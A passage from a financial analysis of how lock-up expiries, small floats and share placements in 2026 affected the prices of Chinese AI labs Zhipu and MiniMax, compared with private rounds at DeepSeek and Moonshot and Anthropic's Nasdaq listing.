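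The handheld-computer maker Palm gives the clearest evidence that a small float can support a wrong price. In March 2000 its parent, 3Com, sold about 5% of Palm and planned to give the rest to 3Com's shareholders, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) found that investors couldn't easily correct the error because Palm shares were so hard to borrow.

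Most lock-up expiries have much smaller effects. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 American lock-ups from 1988 to 1997 and found an average abnormal fall of 1.5% over three days. The fall was larger at companies with venture capital backing. In Hong Kong between 2022 and 2025, technology shares fell by an average of about 4% in the three months after a lock-up ended and 7% in the six months after, according to 钛媒体's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026). Shares that had risen a lot since listing tended to fall more.

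Researchers also disagree about how much lock-ups contributed to the dot-com crash. *Downward-Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares, and the Collapse of Internet Stock Prices* (Paul Schultz, 2008) found that the collapse also hit internet companies that had no lock-up ending at the time.

### Trading in a few million shares

When Zhipu listed, investors could trade about 11.7 million of its shares, or 2.67% of the company. In February the underwriters used an option to sell another 5.6 million, which brought the float to about 17.4 million, or 3.9%. MiniMax's float was about 17.1 million shares, or 5.4%, according to *解禁首日大跌，MiniMax从4100亿跌回现实* (胡, 2026).

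Zhipu's price could therefore move very quickly. On the afternoon of 29 May its shares were up 23%, at a peak of HK$1,993 (Caixin dated this peak to 28 May). They then fell to HK$1,500 in about half an hour and closed at HK$1,595, down 1.4%. The gap between the day's high and low was 30.47% of the previous close, or about HK$220 billion of market capitalisation, roughly eight times the closing value of all tradable shares.

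虎嗅网's *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026) attributes the drop to causes including profit-taking, worry about the July lock-up expiry and fading excitement over Anthropic's latest funding round. None of these explains why the shares fell at half past two, though all are plausible reasons for a fall that week.

On 8 June, Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong. *Hong Kong tech gauge welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone amid slump* (Wu, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley estimated in April that the two could eventually make up 5% to 7% of the index, which would lead funds to buy $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion of their shares. That would have been 31% to 43% of their combined float. But their initial weights were only 0.53% for Zhipu and 0.36% for MiniMax.

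Morgan Stanley's figures imply that about $25 billion was tracking the index. At the initial weights, funds needed about $130 million of Zhipu shares and $90 million of MiniMax shares, or 4.5% and 8% of their floats. That might have moved the prices somewhat, but it was far too little to account for Zhipu's rise. 虎嗅网 quoted a much higher Bloomberg estimate of about HK$51 billion for Zhipu and up to HK$47 billion for MiniMax. Those sums were more than twice Zhipu's float and five times MiniMax's, so the estimate could only refer to purchases after many more shares had become available.

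Investors had known about the change since 22 May and could buy ahead of the funds. Wu reported that Zhipu gained 1.3% and MiniMax fell 8.4% on the day of the change, while the index lost 2.7% in a sell-off across Asia.

Zhipu also joined Stock Connect that day, which let mainland Chinese investors buy its shares through their own exchanges. MiniMax had to wait because companies that give their founders extra votes need a longer trading record to join. Analysts expected it to qualify on 6 August at the earliest, almost a month after its lock-ups ended.

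### How many shares became tradable

On 8 July, Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors became free to sell 25.68 million shares, 5.76% of the company. That raised the float to 43 million shares, or 9.65%, the same number that Zhipu had sold in its offering. The float stayed below 10%, as was widely reported, but only until 13 July, when Zhipu issued 19.78 million more shares to investors and raised it to about 13.5%.

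Most of Zhipu's shares remained off the market. According to the share table in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *PLACING OF NEW H SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026), just over half of the company's shares were unlisted before the July issue. Another 40% were Hong Kong-listed shares that Zhipu hadn't sold in its offering. That matches the 39.99% that 钛媒体 expects to come out of lock-up on 8 January 2027, including shares held by Tencent, Ant, Meituan, venture capital funds and employees.

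MiniMax's figures are harder to establish. 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) puts the newly released shares at nearly 146 million, or 46.44% of the company. Adding the shares that were already trading gives a float of about 52%. The 46% often given for the float counts only the newly released shares.

Other counts of the release include 44.85% from 钛媒体 and just over 48%, or about 153 million shares, from 财新网's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026). 第一财经's *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (2026) gives 63%, but that figure covers only MiniMax's Hong Kong-listed shares and excludes the founders' unlisted Class B stock.

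MiniMax's *THE STOCK EXCHANGE’S APPROVAL OF THE COMPANY AS A COMMERCIAL COMPANY* (2026) lists 91.5 million shares, 29.2% of the company, that its founders and senior managers could not sell until January 2027. The float could therefore be at most about 71%, and less if other holders had agreed to longer lock-ups. An estimate of 52% is within that limit but can't be confirmed from the filing.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
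|---|---|---|
| Tradable before July | 17.4 million shares (3.9%) | 17.1 million (5.4%) |
| Released in July | 25.7 million (5.8%) | about 146 million (46.4%) |
| Tradable after the release | 43.0 million (9.7%) | about 163 million (52%) |
| Tradable after July's new share issue | 62.8 million (13.5%) | about 198 million (57%) |
| Value of released shares at the previous close | HK$41 billion | HK$53 billion |

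The two releases were worth fairly similar amounts, but MiniMax's was far larger relative to the company because MiniMax was worth only about a sixth as much as Zhipu. The number of MiniMax's tradable shares increased more than ninefold, and Zhipu's about 2.5 times.

### Opposite reactions

Zhipu's shares closed 13.35% higher on 8 July, at HK$1,825. MiniMax's shares rose as much as 9.6% on the morning of 9 July but closed 17.98% lower, at HK$297.40.

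Miller's argument suggests that MiniMax's share price should have fallen more. Suppose estimates of each company's value range from 50% below the average to 50% above it, and investors have just enough money to hold all its shares. By the formula above, the extra shares would then reduce Zhipu's price by about 4% and MiniMax's by about 32%. Those assumptions are arbitrary, but under almost any others the model would still predict a much bigger fall for MiniMax than for Zhipu. The model also doesn't explain why Zhipu's price would rise.

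The price falls before the lock-ups expired help explain Zhipu's gain. Between 22 June and the last close before each expiry, Zhipu fell 33% and MiniMax 41%. Zhipu lost 14.6% on 6 July alone, according to *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026). Investors had known both dates since January, and some probably sold early to avoid a rush. When few of Zhipu's cornerstone investors seemed eager to sell, the shares recovered much of what they had just lost.

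The investors who could sell also differed between the two companies. At Zhipu, the largest was JSC International Investment Fund, which has Chinese state backing and held 12 million of the 25.68 million released shares. Investors with nearly 70% of the released shares had publicly said they would hold them long term. At MiniMax, the sellers could include venture capital funds that had bought long before the listing. Such funds eventually have to return money to their own backers, and 钛媒体 reports that they could still make several times, or even dozens of times, their investment by selling at July prices.

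More than 80% of MiniMax's early shareholders and cornerstone investors had also promised to stay invested, including Alibaba, the game developer miHoYo and the investment firm IDG. If that figure refers to shares rather than investors, the remaining 20% came to about 29 million shares, still 1.7 times MiniMax's previous float.

Investors seem to have sold far fewer shares on the first day. 证券时报 reported that the five brokers with the largest net sales sold about 4.1 million more MiniMax shares than they bought. Those shares were worth roughly HK$1.2 billion, while MiniMax's market capitalisation fell by about HK$20 billion. Morgan Stanley's clients accounted for more than 60% of the five brokers' net sales, and some early investors had moved their shares to Morgan Stanley shortly beforehand. This suggests that early investors were selling, but for MiniMax's value to fall that much, other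 investors must also have become much less willing to buy.

Mainland investors might have supplied some of that demand. Yuan Mei, a research director at the parent company of the consultancy LiveReport, told 证券时报 that Stock Connect had given Zhipu a steady source of buyers while MiniMax had none.

Zhipu was also still benefiting from GLM-5.2, whereas developers had complained about the pricing of MiniMax's M3. One found that a coding plan had gone from 49 yuan to 175 yuan for heavy use, according to 胡. Citi had cut its target price for MiniMax from HK$1,330 to HK$533, citing the weak response to M3 and doubts about whether users would stay. New Chinese rules on companion apps, due on 15 July, would ban companies from offering virtual partners to minors, which threatened one of MiniMax's main products. Goldman Sachs was more positive, reporting on 3 July that MiniMax's managers were confident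 of reaching $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year.

Two companies are too few to separate the effect of the size of the release from the effects of shareholder type, access to mainland buyers and the quality of the latest model, and all four favoured Zhipu. The comparison does show that ending a lock-up does not always lower the price. Supply probably mattered, since none of MiniMax's other problems began on 9 July. But the 18% fall could mean either that scarcity had inflated the price or that investors treated sales by well-informed early backers as bad news about the business.

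### From July to late October

MiniMax fell another 9.7% on 10 July and 17.1% on 13 July, to HK$222.60, a loss of nearly 39% in three trading days. Only the first day's fall is reasonably clean evidence about the lock-ups, because MiniMax announced on the second day that it was selling new shares.

Zhipu eventually fell further. Its shares were at about HK$1,195 by the end of August and touched HK$447 on 22 October, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). MiniMax fell to HK$159.10 that day, below its January offer price of HK$165.

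| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Last close before release | HK$1,610 | HK$362.60 |
| Close on day of release | HK$1,825 | HK$297.40 |
| Low on 22 October | HK$447 | HK$159.10 |
| Change on day of release | +13% | −18% |
| Change from last close before release to October low | −72% | −56% |

Measured from just before the lock-ups ended, MiniMax's shares had done worse than Zhipu's by 9 July, but Zhipu's had lost more by October. Zhipu's larger decline is hard to attribute to newly released shares, because the company had no further lock-up expiry in those months, and even after its July share issue more than 86% of the company was outside the float. Investors may have been preparing for the much larger release due in January 2027, but they already knew about it in June, when they were paying HK$2,410 a share.

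MiniMax had a second release of shares. In June, 虎嗅网 had expected it to make another 12.44% of the company tradable in October, bringing the total to about 65%. On 22 October MiniMax dropped more than 7% at its lowest point, but Zhipu dropped nearly 10% without a release. The Hang Seng Index and the Hang Seng Tech Index had been falling, and several other recently listed companies lost more than 10% that day.

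Manycore Tech, a Hangzhou software company, is a closer parallel to MiniMax in July. Early investors became free to sell 92.64% of its shares on 19 October, and the shares lost more than half their value that month. The day after the release, its managers promised not to sell for a year, but the shares kept falling. The release hurt Manycore's shares, though the market was already weak.

At their October lows, Zhipu was worth about $27 billion and MiniMax about $7 billion, or 2.8% and 0.7% of Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. Zhipu had lost most of the ground it had gained on Anthropic since January, when it was worth 2.1% as much. MiniMax was much further behind than in January, when it was worth 4% as much as Anthropic.

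### The July fundraisings

Hong Kong generally forbids newly listed companies to issue more shares for six months, so neither lab could sell new shares at its high price in the spring. Both moved to issue shares almost as soon as they could.

Before trading on 9 July, Zhipu agreed to place 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each. The price was 12.99% below the previous close and 6.72% below the average close of the past five trading days. Investors usually expect a discount for taking a large block of shares. The sale raised HK$31.41 billion ($4 billion), and Zhipu's law firm, Linklaters (2026), called it by far the year's largest share sale in Asia's technology and AI sector.

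Zhipu's existing shareholders didn't seem to mind the placement. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported that the stock rose as much as 9% that morning. The terms allowed Zhipu to sell to large US institutions, although it had barred all US persons from its January offering.

MiniMax announced its own fundraising of HK$16 billion ($2 billion) on 10 July. It sold 35.6 million new shares for HK$9.54 billion, at HK$268 each, about 10% below the last close before the announcement. It also borrowed HK$6.5 billion by issuing convertible bonds, which pay no interest and mature in 2027. Bondholders can exchange them for MiniMax shares at HK$335 each, 12.6% above the same close.

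By 13 July, the day before the share sale was completed, MiniMax's share price was 17% below what the buyers had agreed to pay. 证券时报 considered the fundraising one reason for the continuing fall.

Both companies wanted the money largely for computing and research. Zhipu had already spent almost 94% of the HK$4.9 billion in net proceeds from its January offering, including everything set aside for research. It planned to use 55% of the July proceeds for research and development, 15% for business expansion and acquisitions, and 30% for working capital, debt and other general purposes, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *COMPLETION OF PLACING OF NEW H SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026). The research money would be used to buy and rent computing power and to repay loans Zhipu took out to reserve it.

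That research share came to about HK$17.3 billion ($2.2 billion), 4.7 times what Zhipu spent on research in 2025. Zhipu expected to spend it by the end of 2027. If it did so at an even pace, the July sale alone would pay for about three times its 2025 research spending each year.

MiniMax assigned 80% of its proceeds to AI infrastructure and model research, including new AI chips and fast networks to connect them, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026). The rest would help it sell its agent products worldwide. The 80% came to about $1.6 billion, more than six times what MiniMax spent on research and development in 2025.

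Zhipu's two sales show how much more computing a lab can afford when its shares are expensive. The cost to existing owners is dilution, the percentage of the company that new shareholders receive:

dilution = new shares ÷ total shares after the sale

In January, Zhipu issued 43.04 million shares, including the extra shares sold by the underwriters, or 9.65% of its new total of 445.84 million. In July, it issued 19.78 million shares, or 4.25% of its new total of 465.62 million.

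| | Zhipu, January | Zhipu, July | MiniMax, July (shares only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share | HK$116.20 | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| Share of company sold | 9.65% | 4.25% | 10.19% |
| Money raised | HK$5.0 billion | HK$31.4 billion | HK$9.5 billion |
| Money raised for each 1% sold | HK$0.52 billion | HK$7.4 billion | HK$0.94 billion |

In July, Zhipu raised more than six times as much money as in January by selling a stake less than half as large, so each 1% of the company brought in about 14 times as much. To raise the July sum at the January price, Zhipu would have had to issue 270 million shares and sell 38% of the company.

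US labs had a still greater advantage. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May by selling about 6.7% of itself, or roughly $9.7 billion for each 1%. Zhipu raised about $950 million for each 1% it sold in July, up from $66 million in January. Even at July's price, Zhipu's owners had to give up about ten times as large a share of their company as Anthropic's owners did to buy the same amount of computing.

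At the 22 October low, the shares that Zhipu had sold for HK$31.4 billion were worth HK$8.8 billion. Zhipu kept the money it had raised, and the buyers bore the loss. If Zhipu had waited until then to raise the same amount, its owners would have had to give up at least 13.6% of the company, even without a discount.

MiniMax had less protection because about two-fifths of the money it raised in July was debt. If bondholders exchanged all their bonds, they would receive 19.4 million shares, about 5.3% of the enlarged company, according to MiniMax's *COMPLETION OF PLACING OF 35,600,000 NEW CLASS A SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE*. None had done so by the end of October, according to MiniMax's monthly share return. From their October low, MiniMax's shares would have had to more than double to make an exchange at HK$335 worthwhile. Unless the shares recover that far by the time the bonds mature in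 2027, MiniMax will have to repay bondholders HK$6.5 billion, more than ten times its 2025 revenue.

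## July to October 2026: the prices of other Chinese labs

In mid-2026, Zhipu and MiniMax were the only pure-play Chinese labs listed on a stock exchange, so comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic usually used them to represent all Chinese labs. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were equally prominent, were private, but both sold shares that year to technology companies, investment funds and state investors. If Hong Kong's small floats and eager retail buyers were the main reason for Zhipu's high price, DeepSeek and Moonshot should have been much cheaper than Zhipu relative to their sales.

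### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had paid for the lab's research. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) notes that the fund could have kept paying for it for years. But rival labs were luring away DeepSeek's researchers with stock options, and some reports suggested that Liang turned to outside investors to make the company more attractive to staff. Options are easier to value once investors have set a price for the company.

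In June, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round, at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). China Money Network's *DeepSeek Plans $74 Billion Valuation Fundraising for Onshore IPO* (2026) gives a post-money valuation of about $52 billion. That was roughly five times the valuation of around $10 billion at which DeepSeek had opened itself to outside capital in April.

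Gordon reports that Tencent, the retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL accepted non-voting shares and promised not to sell for five years. China's national AI investment fund received voting rights and had no lock-up. Liang personally invested 20 billion yuan, about 40% of the total. Other investors therefore paid about $4.4 billion for roughly 8.5% of DeepSeek.

Liang's own purchase is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek was worth, since Liang controlled the company and had a reason to want a high valuation. The restrictions on commercial investors, however, probably lowered the price, since these investors would have paid more for shares with votes that they could sell before 2031.

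By mid-July, DeepSeek was seeking more money at a $71 billion valuation, Dina reported in *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (2026). In late August, it was close to raising another $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion before the new money, or about $81 billion after it, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). DeepSeek wanted to add about a gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly the power use of the largest AI data centres, and was also raising its API prices.

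The round closed in October at $15 billion, nearly twice the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. If DeepSeek kept August's price, the larger sum would bring its post-money valuation to $89 billion.

China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026) puts DeepSeek's annual revenue at $400 million to $500 million. On that estimate, investors paid 104 to 130 times revenue in June. At August's $81 billion valuation, the multiple would be 162 to 203, though DeepSeek's revenue may have grown by then.

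### Moonshot

Beijing-based Moonshot makes the Kimi chatbot and models. On 31 December 2025, a week before Zhipu listed, founder Yang Zhilin told staff in an internal letter that private markets were currently more efficient for AI startups. Moonshot had just raised more than $500 million and had over 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in cash. This account of the letter comes from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's report on Zhipu's debut, so the wording may not be exact.

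Events in the first half of 2026 gave Yang's argument some support. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May and DeepSeek raised its $7.4 billion in June, while Hong Kong's six-month ban on new share issues still applied to Zhipu and MiniMax.

Once Zhipu could sell shares, however, it got a much better price than Moonshot. Its July placing raised about $950 million for each 1% of the company. That month, Moonshot was close to finishing a round at a valuation just above $30 billion, or about $300 million for each 1%. Moonshot's annualised revenue had reached $300 million in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*), so the new investors were paying about 100 times revenue.

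In July, Moonshot also released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It topped several benchmarks, and demand strained Moonshot's computing capacity. By early September, Moonshot was negotiating another funding round at a $50 billion valuation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). It was also discussing deals that would let Microsoft, Amazon and Google host Kimi and give Moonshot a share of the revenue. Such deals would recover some of the money that open-weight labs usually lose when other companies host their models.

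In the first days of September, Moonshot also applied confidentially to list on the Hong Kong exchange, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). It hoped to raise about $3 billion, roughly 6% of its value at $50 billion. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* adds that Moonshot first had to unwind its overseas holding company because of Chinese regulators. The listing still needed regulatory approval, and US officials were scrutinising Moonshot over alleged technology infringements.

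The letter concerned conditions in December, so the application doesn't necessarily mean that Yang was wrong then. Moonshot had since grown far larger, and a model as big as K3 is expensive to run.

### First-half results

Zhipu and MiniMax grew very quickly in the first half of 2026, but earned less on each dollar of sales than before. Rhodium Group estimated MiniMax's gross margin for the half, and the other figures come from the companies' results and briefings.

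| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan ($140 million) | $116.6 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | about 18% |
| Earlier gross margin | 50.0% (first half of 2025) | 23.3% (first nine months of 2025) |
| Annualised revenue in August | $1.6 billion (cloud only) | more than $800 million |

Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold from a year earlier, but its gross profit grew only about 2.6-fold, from 95 million to 252 million yuan, because the new revenue came from low-margin cloud sales. AIX财经, a Chinese business site, put Zhipu's loss at about 2 billion yuan, or twice revenue. A year earlier, the loss was 9 to 12 times revenue, depending on which accounting items are included.

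Most of MiniMax's growth came from selling models to developers and businesses. Revenue from those sales rose about eightfold, from $9 million to $74 million, while consumer revenue roughly doubled to $43 million. This shift should have raised MiniMax's overall margin, since it had previously earned much higher margins from developers than from its apps. If Rhodium's estimate is right, price cuts or higher computing costs more than offset this.

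### The falls in August and October

By 31 August, when Zhipu discussed these results with investors, its shares had lost half their June value. Its multiple had fallen much further, from at least 245 to about 45, because its cloud revenue had risen sharply in the meantime.

The shares then fell another 63% to their low on 22 October. Chinese reports linked that day's losses to the weak Hong Kong market. That weakness explains only part of Zhipu's fall over those weeks, which was far larger than a broad index's normal fall in a downturn.

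Doubts about the quality of Zhipu's growth probably contributed. AIX财经 wrote in the headline of its report on the results that Zhipu had yet to prove itself. Zhipu's cloud business was small in 2025, so investors had little history for judging how many of its pay-by-use customers would stay.

Zhipu was also losing the advantage of being one of the few listed Chinese AI labs. In June, 钛媒体's *智谱与MiniMax回A遭遇“七月围城”* argued that once investors had other AI labs to choose from, a lab's defences against competitors would be the only firm basis for its valuation. By September, Moonshot had applied to list and DeepSeek was preparing to. Investors who wanted a Chinese AI lab could wait a few months for either one, and K3 gave them a reason to consider waiting. The timing fits this explanation, but the market fell in the same weeks, so it is hard to tell how much scarcity mattered.

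### Public and private prices

The table compares the four labs using the nearest available revenue figure for each date. Multiples based on older revenue are probably too high because the labs were growing quickly.

| | Date in 2026 | Source of price | Value | Revenue a year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | June | private round | $52 billion | $400–500 million | 104–130 |
| Zhipu | 22 June | stock market | $137 billion | $560 million at most | at least 245 |
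| Zhipu | 8 July | stock market | $104 billion | $1 billion (early July) | 104 |
| MiniMax | 9 July | stock market | $12 billion | over $300 million (May) | below 40 |
| Moonshot | mid-July | private round | just over $30 billion | $300 million (June) | about 100 |
| DeepSeek | late August | private talks | $81 billion | $400–500 million | 162–203 |
| Zhipu | 31 August | stock market | $71 billion | $1.6 billion (August) | 45 |
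| Moonshot | early September | private talks | $50 billion | $300 million (June) | 167 |
| Zhipu | 22 October, low | stock market | $27 billion | $1.6 billion (August) | 17 |
| MiniMax | 22 October, low | stock market | $7 billion | over $800 million (August) | below 9 |

The May revenue figure for MiniMax comes from 虎嗅网. All the Zhipu figures cover only its cloud business, so its true multiples were slightly lower.

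On 22 June, Zhipu's price was unusually high for a Chinese lab. It was worth 2.6 times as much as DeepSeek, although their revenue was probably similar, and its multiple was about twice as high. By 8 July, Zhipu's multiple was close to Moonshot's and to the lower estimate for DeepSeek. By the end of August, Zhipu was worth less than DeepSeek, even though it appeared to have three or four times the revenue.

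MiniMax was cheaper than both private labs throughout. Stock market investors therefore paid more than private investors for only one Chinese lab, and only briefly. Each lab's price seems to have depended more on the quality of its business than on where its shares were sold.

Profit margins explain much of the August difference between Zhipu's and DeepSeek's revenue multiples. DeepSeek was valued at about 240 times gross profit, assuming the middle of the revenue estimate and a 75% margin on all revenue, which is the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for its API. Zhipu was valued at about 181 times gross profit, assuming its API margin of 24.6%. DeepSeek's multiple was therefore only a third higher than Zhipu's on gross profit, compared with four times as high on revenue. These estimates are rough, particularly because DeepSeek's revenue figure was at least six weeks old.

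Private prices may also be distorted in the way that a small float distorts stock prices. In DeepSeek's June round, a few willing buyers bought a small part of the company, and pessimists could not short its shares. Investors other than Liang put in $4.4 billion, close to the value of the trades behind Zhipu's rise in May. 钛媒体 reports that Zhipu gained nearly HK$400 billion in market value that month on trades worth only about $4 billion.

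The similar multiples of Zhipu and Moonshot in July therefore don't prove that either was reasonable. They do suggest that the Hong Kong market wasn't the main reason Chinese labs looked expensive beside American ones. Investors in private rounds valued DeepSeek and Moonshot at about 100 times revenue or more, around five times Anthropic's multiple in May. In June, being listed may have roughly doubled Zhipu's multiple on top of that.

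By October, the comparison had reversed. At its low, Zhipu traded at 17 times August revenue, less than the 21 times that investors had paid for Anthropic in May. DeepSeek closed its enlarged round in October, probably on terms it had largely settled in August. A private company can also postpone a funding round when investors offer too little, so its old valuation stays in use.

The same is true of OpenAI and of Anthropic before its November listing. Comparing Zhipu's price on a bad day with an American lab's last funding round makes the gap look wider than it would if both had daily prices, unless the American lab's value had risen since that round. The private Chinese labs are a fairer comparison in this respect because their valuations also came from funding rounds. DeepSeek was worth 5.4% as much as Anthropic in June and 8.4% at August's proposed price. Moonshot was worth about 3.1%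 as much as Anthropic in July and 5.2% in September. Both were below a tenth of Anthropic's value, as Zhipu was for most of the year.

### Second listings in Shanghai

Zhipu and MiniMax both planned to sell A-shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, where DeepSeek also hoped to list. According to Gordon, companies that Beijing regards as national champions tend to list on the mainland, at least at first, while large internet companies prefer Hong Kong. Mainland exchanges offer better access to domestic savers and Hong Kong to foreign funds, so listing in both places would let Zhipu and MiniMax raise money from either group.

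钛媒体 thought the hope of a higher price in Shanghai was part of the attraction, but that the need for money mattered more. It pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI computing, while the Chinese labs were still making losses.

Unprofitable companies can list on the STAR Market under its fifth set of listing standards, which date from 2019 and test expected market value and research progress instead of profit. All 20 companies that had used the standards by mid-2025 were drug developers, according to *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (智谱资讯, 2026), a repost of a 21世纪经济报道 article. On 17 June 2026, the head of China's securities regulator, Wu Qing, said that developers of large AI models would be able to use the standards too. The Shanghai exchange published detailed rules the same day.

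A lab that uses this route must meet several conditions:

- It must have an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan ($591 million), according to Shen, in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*.
- Its main business must be developing large models itself, providing model services or building applications with models.
- It must have a clear technical advantage and major research results, or lead an important national AI project. 上海证券交易所, the Shanghai exchange, lists the evidence a company should discuss, including its models' size, abilities, safety and ranking on major Chinese and foreign tests over the past year.
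- It must have launched at least one large model that is in large-scale use when it applies, according to the exchange's announcement of the rules. It also needs the relevant government approvals and a large potential market.

Zhipu and MiniMax would easily pass the market-value test. Even at their October lows, Zhipu was worth about 45 times the minimum and MiniMax about 12 times. Both also had models in wide use. The technical test depends more on judgement, but Zhipu's high coding rankings in June would count in its favour.

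Zhipu was further along. On 1 June it announced a board-approved plan to raise up to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion). It would spend 12 billion yuan on its general-purpose models, 2 billion on its cloud platform and 1 billion on working capital, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June, the day the company's value closed above HK$1 trillion.

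Before applying to a mainland exchange, a company must complete "tutoring", in which a broker prepares its managers for the duties of a listed company. In early July, some Chinese media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn from tutoring. Zhipu called the reports seriously inconsistent with the facts and said on 7 July that it had finished its tutoring (可杨, 2026, *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*). The next steps were a formal application, the exchange's review and registration with the securities regulator.

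MiniMax started later, signing a tutoring agreement with CITIC Securities on 29 May. The regulator published the filing the next day. On 31 May, MiniMax told Hong Kong investors that it had hired advisers to help it meet the STAR Market's conditions. Unlike Zhipu, it had not said how many shares it would sell or how it would use the money.

The fall in Zhipu's share price meant that its Shanghai plan would dilute existing owners much more. The plan allows Zhipu to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million A-shares. To raise the full 15 billion yuan, it would need a price of about HK$1,890 a share if it issued the minimum, well below the market price on 22 June, or about HK$444 if it issued the maximum. Its shares touched HK$447 on 22 October. If mainland investors had paid that price, Zhipu would have had to issue almost every share the plan allowed, or about 7.6% of the enlarged company.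 At the June closing price, it could have raised the same amount with new shares equal to about 1.5% of the company, although the plan's minimum was slightly higher than that.

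## November and December 2026: Anthropic lists on Nasdaq

On 26 October, four days after Zhipu and MiniMax hit their October lows, Anthropic published its prospectus. Its shares began trading on 19 November. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had listed in June, but Anthropic was the first US company to list whose main business is large AI models. Until then, comparisons between Chinese and US labs had used the Chinese lab's daily share price and the price from the US lab's last funding round. Anthropic's last round was in May, and its annualised revenue had since risen from $47 billion to $81 billion.

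### What the prospectus disclosed

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). January's multiples used a press estimate of $4.5 billion, so they barely change. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone exceeded the total for 2025. The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

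| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from previous quarter | not given | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | not given | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The adjusted margin leaves out the donation charges and share-based pay. Without them, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the previous quarter. Zhipu and MiniMax both had large adjusted losses in 2025.

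Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, far larger than its operating loss. Most of the third-quarter loss came from convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's shares did, and this produced the same kind of accounting loss as MiniMax's preferred shares had in 2025. Some of Anthropic's notes seem to have remained outstanding after its listing, so a rising share price could produce more such losses.

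Existing customers supplied much of the growth. Those who had been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by the end of September. About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous twelve months. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which was small compared with the $5.4 billion increase.

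By 31 October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is 19% more than third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. But the company warned investors that its growth might slow, as Ehsan noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

The largest number in the prospectus was the $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027, or 87% of October's annualised revenue. Anthropic expects the cumulative amount due to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that figure includes the first year, the average for the following three and a quarter years is about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's sales must therefore keep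 growing to cover its computing bills, and under some contracts it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

Zhipu set aside about $2.2 billion from its July share sale for research and development through 2027. Anthropic's computing commitments for a single year are 32 times that amount. The commitments are a risk to Anthropic's shareholders if demand weakens, but they give the company access to computing that neither Chinese lab could afford.

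### The offering

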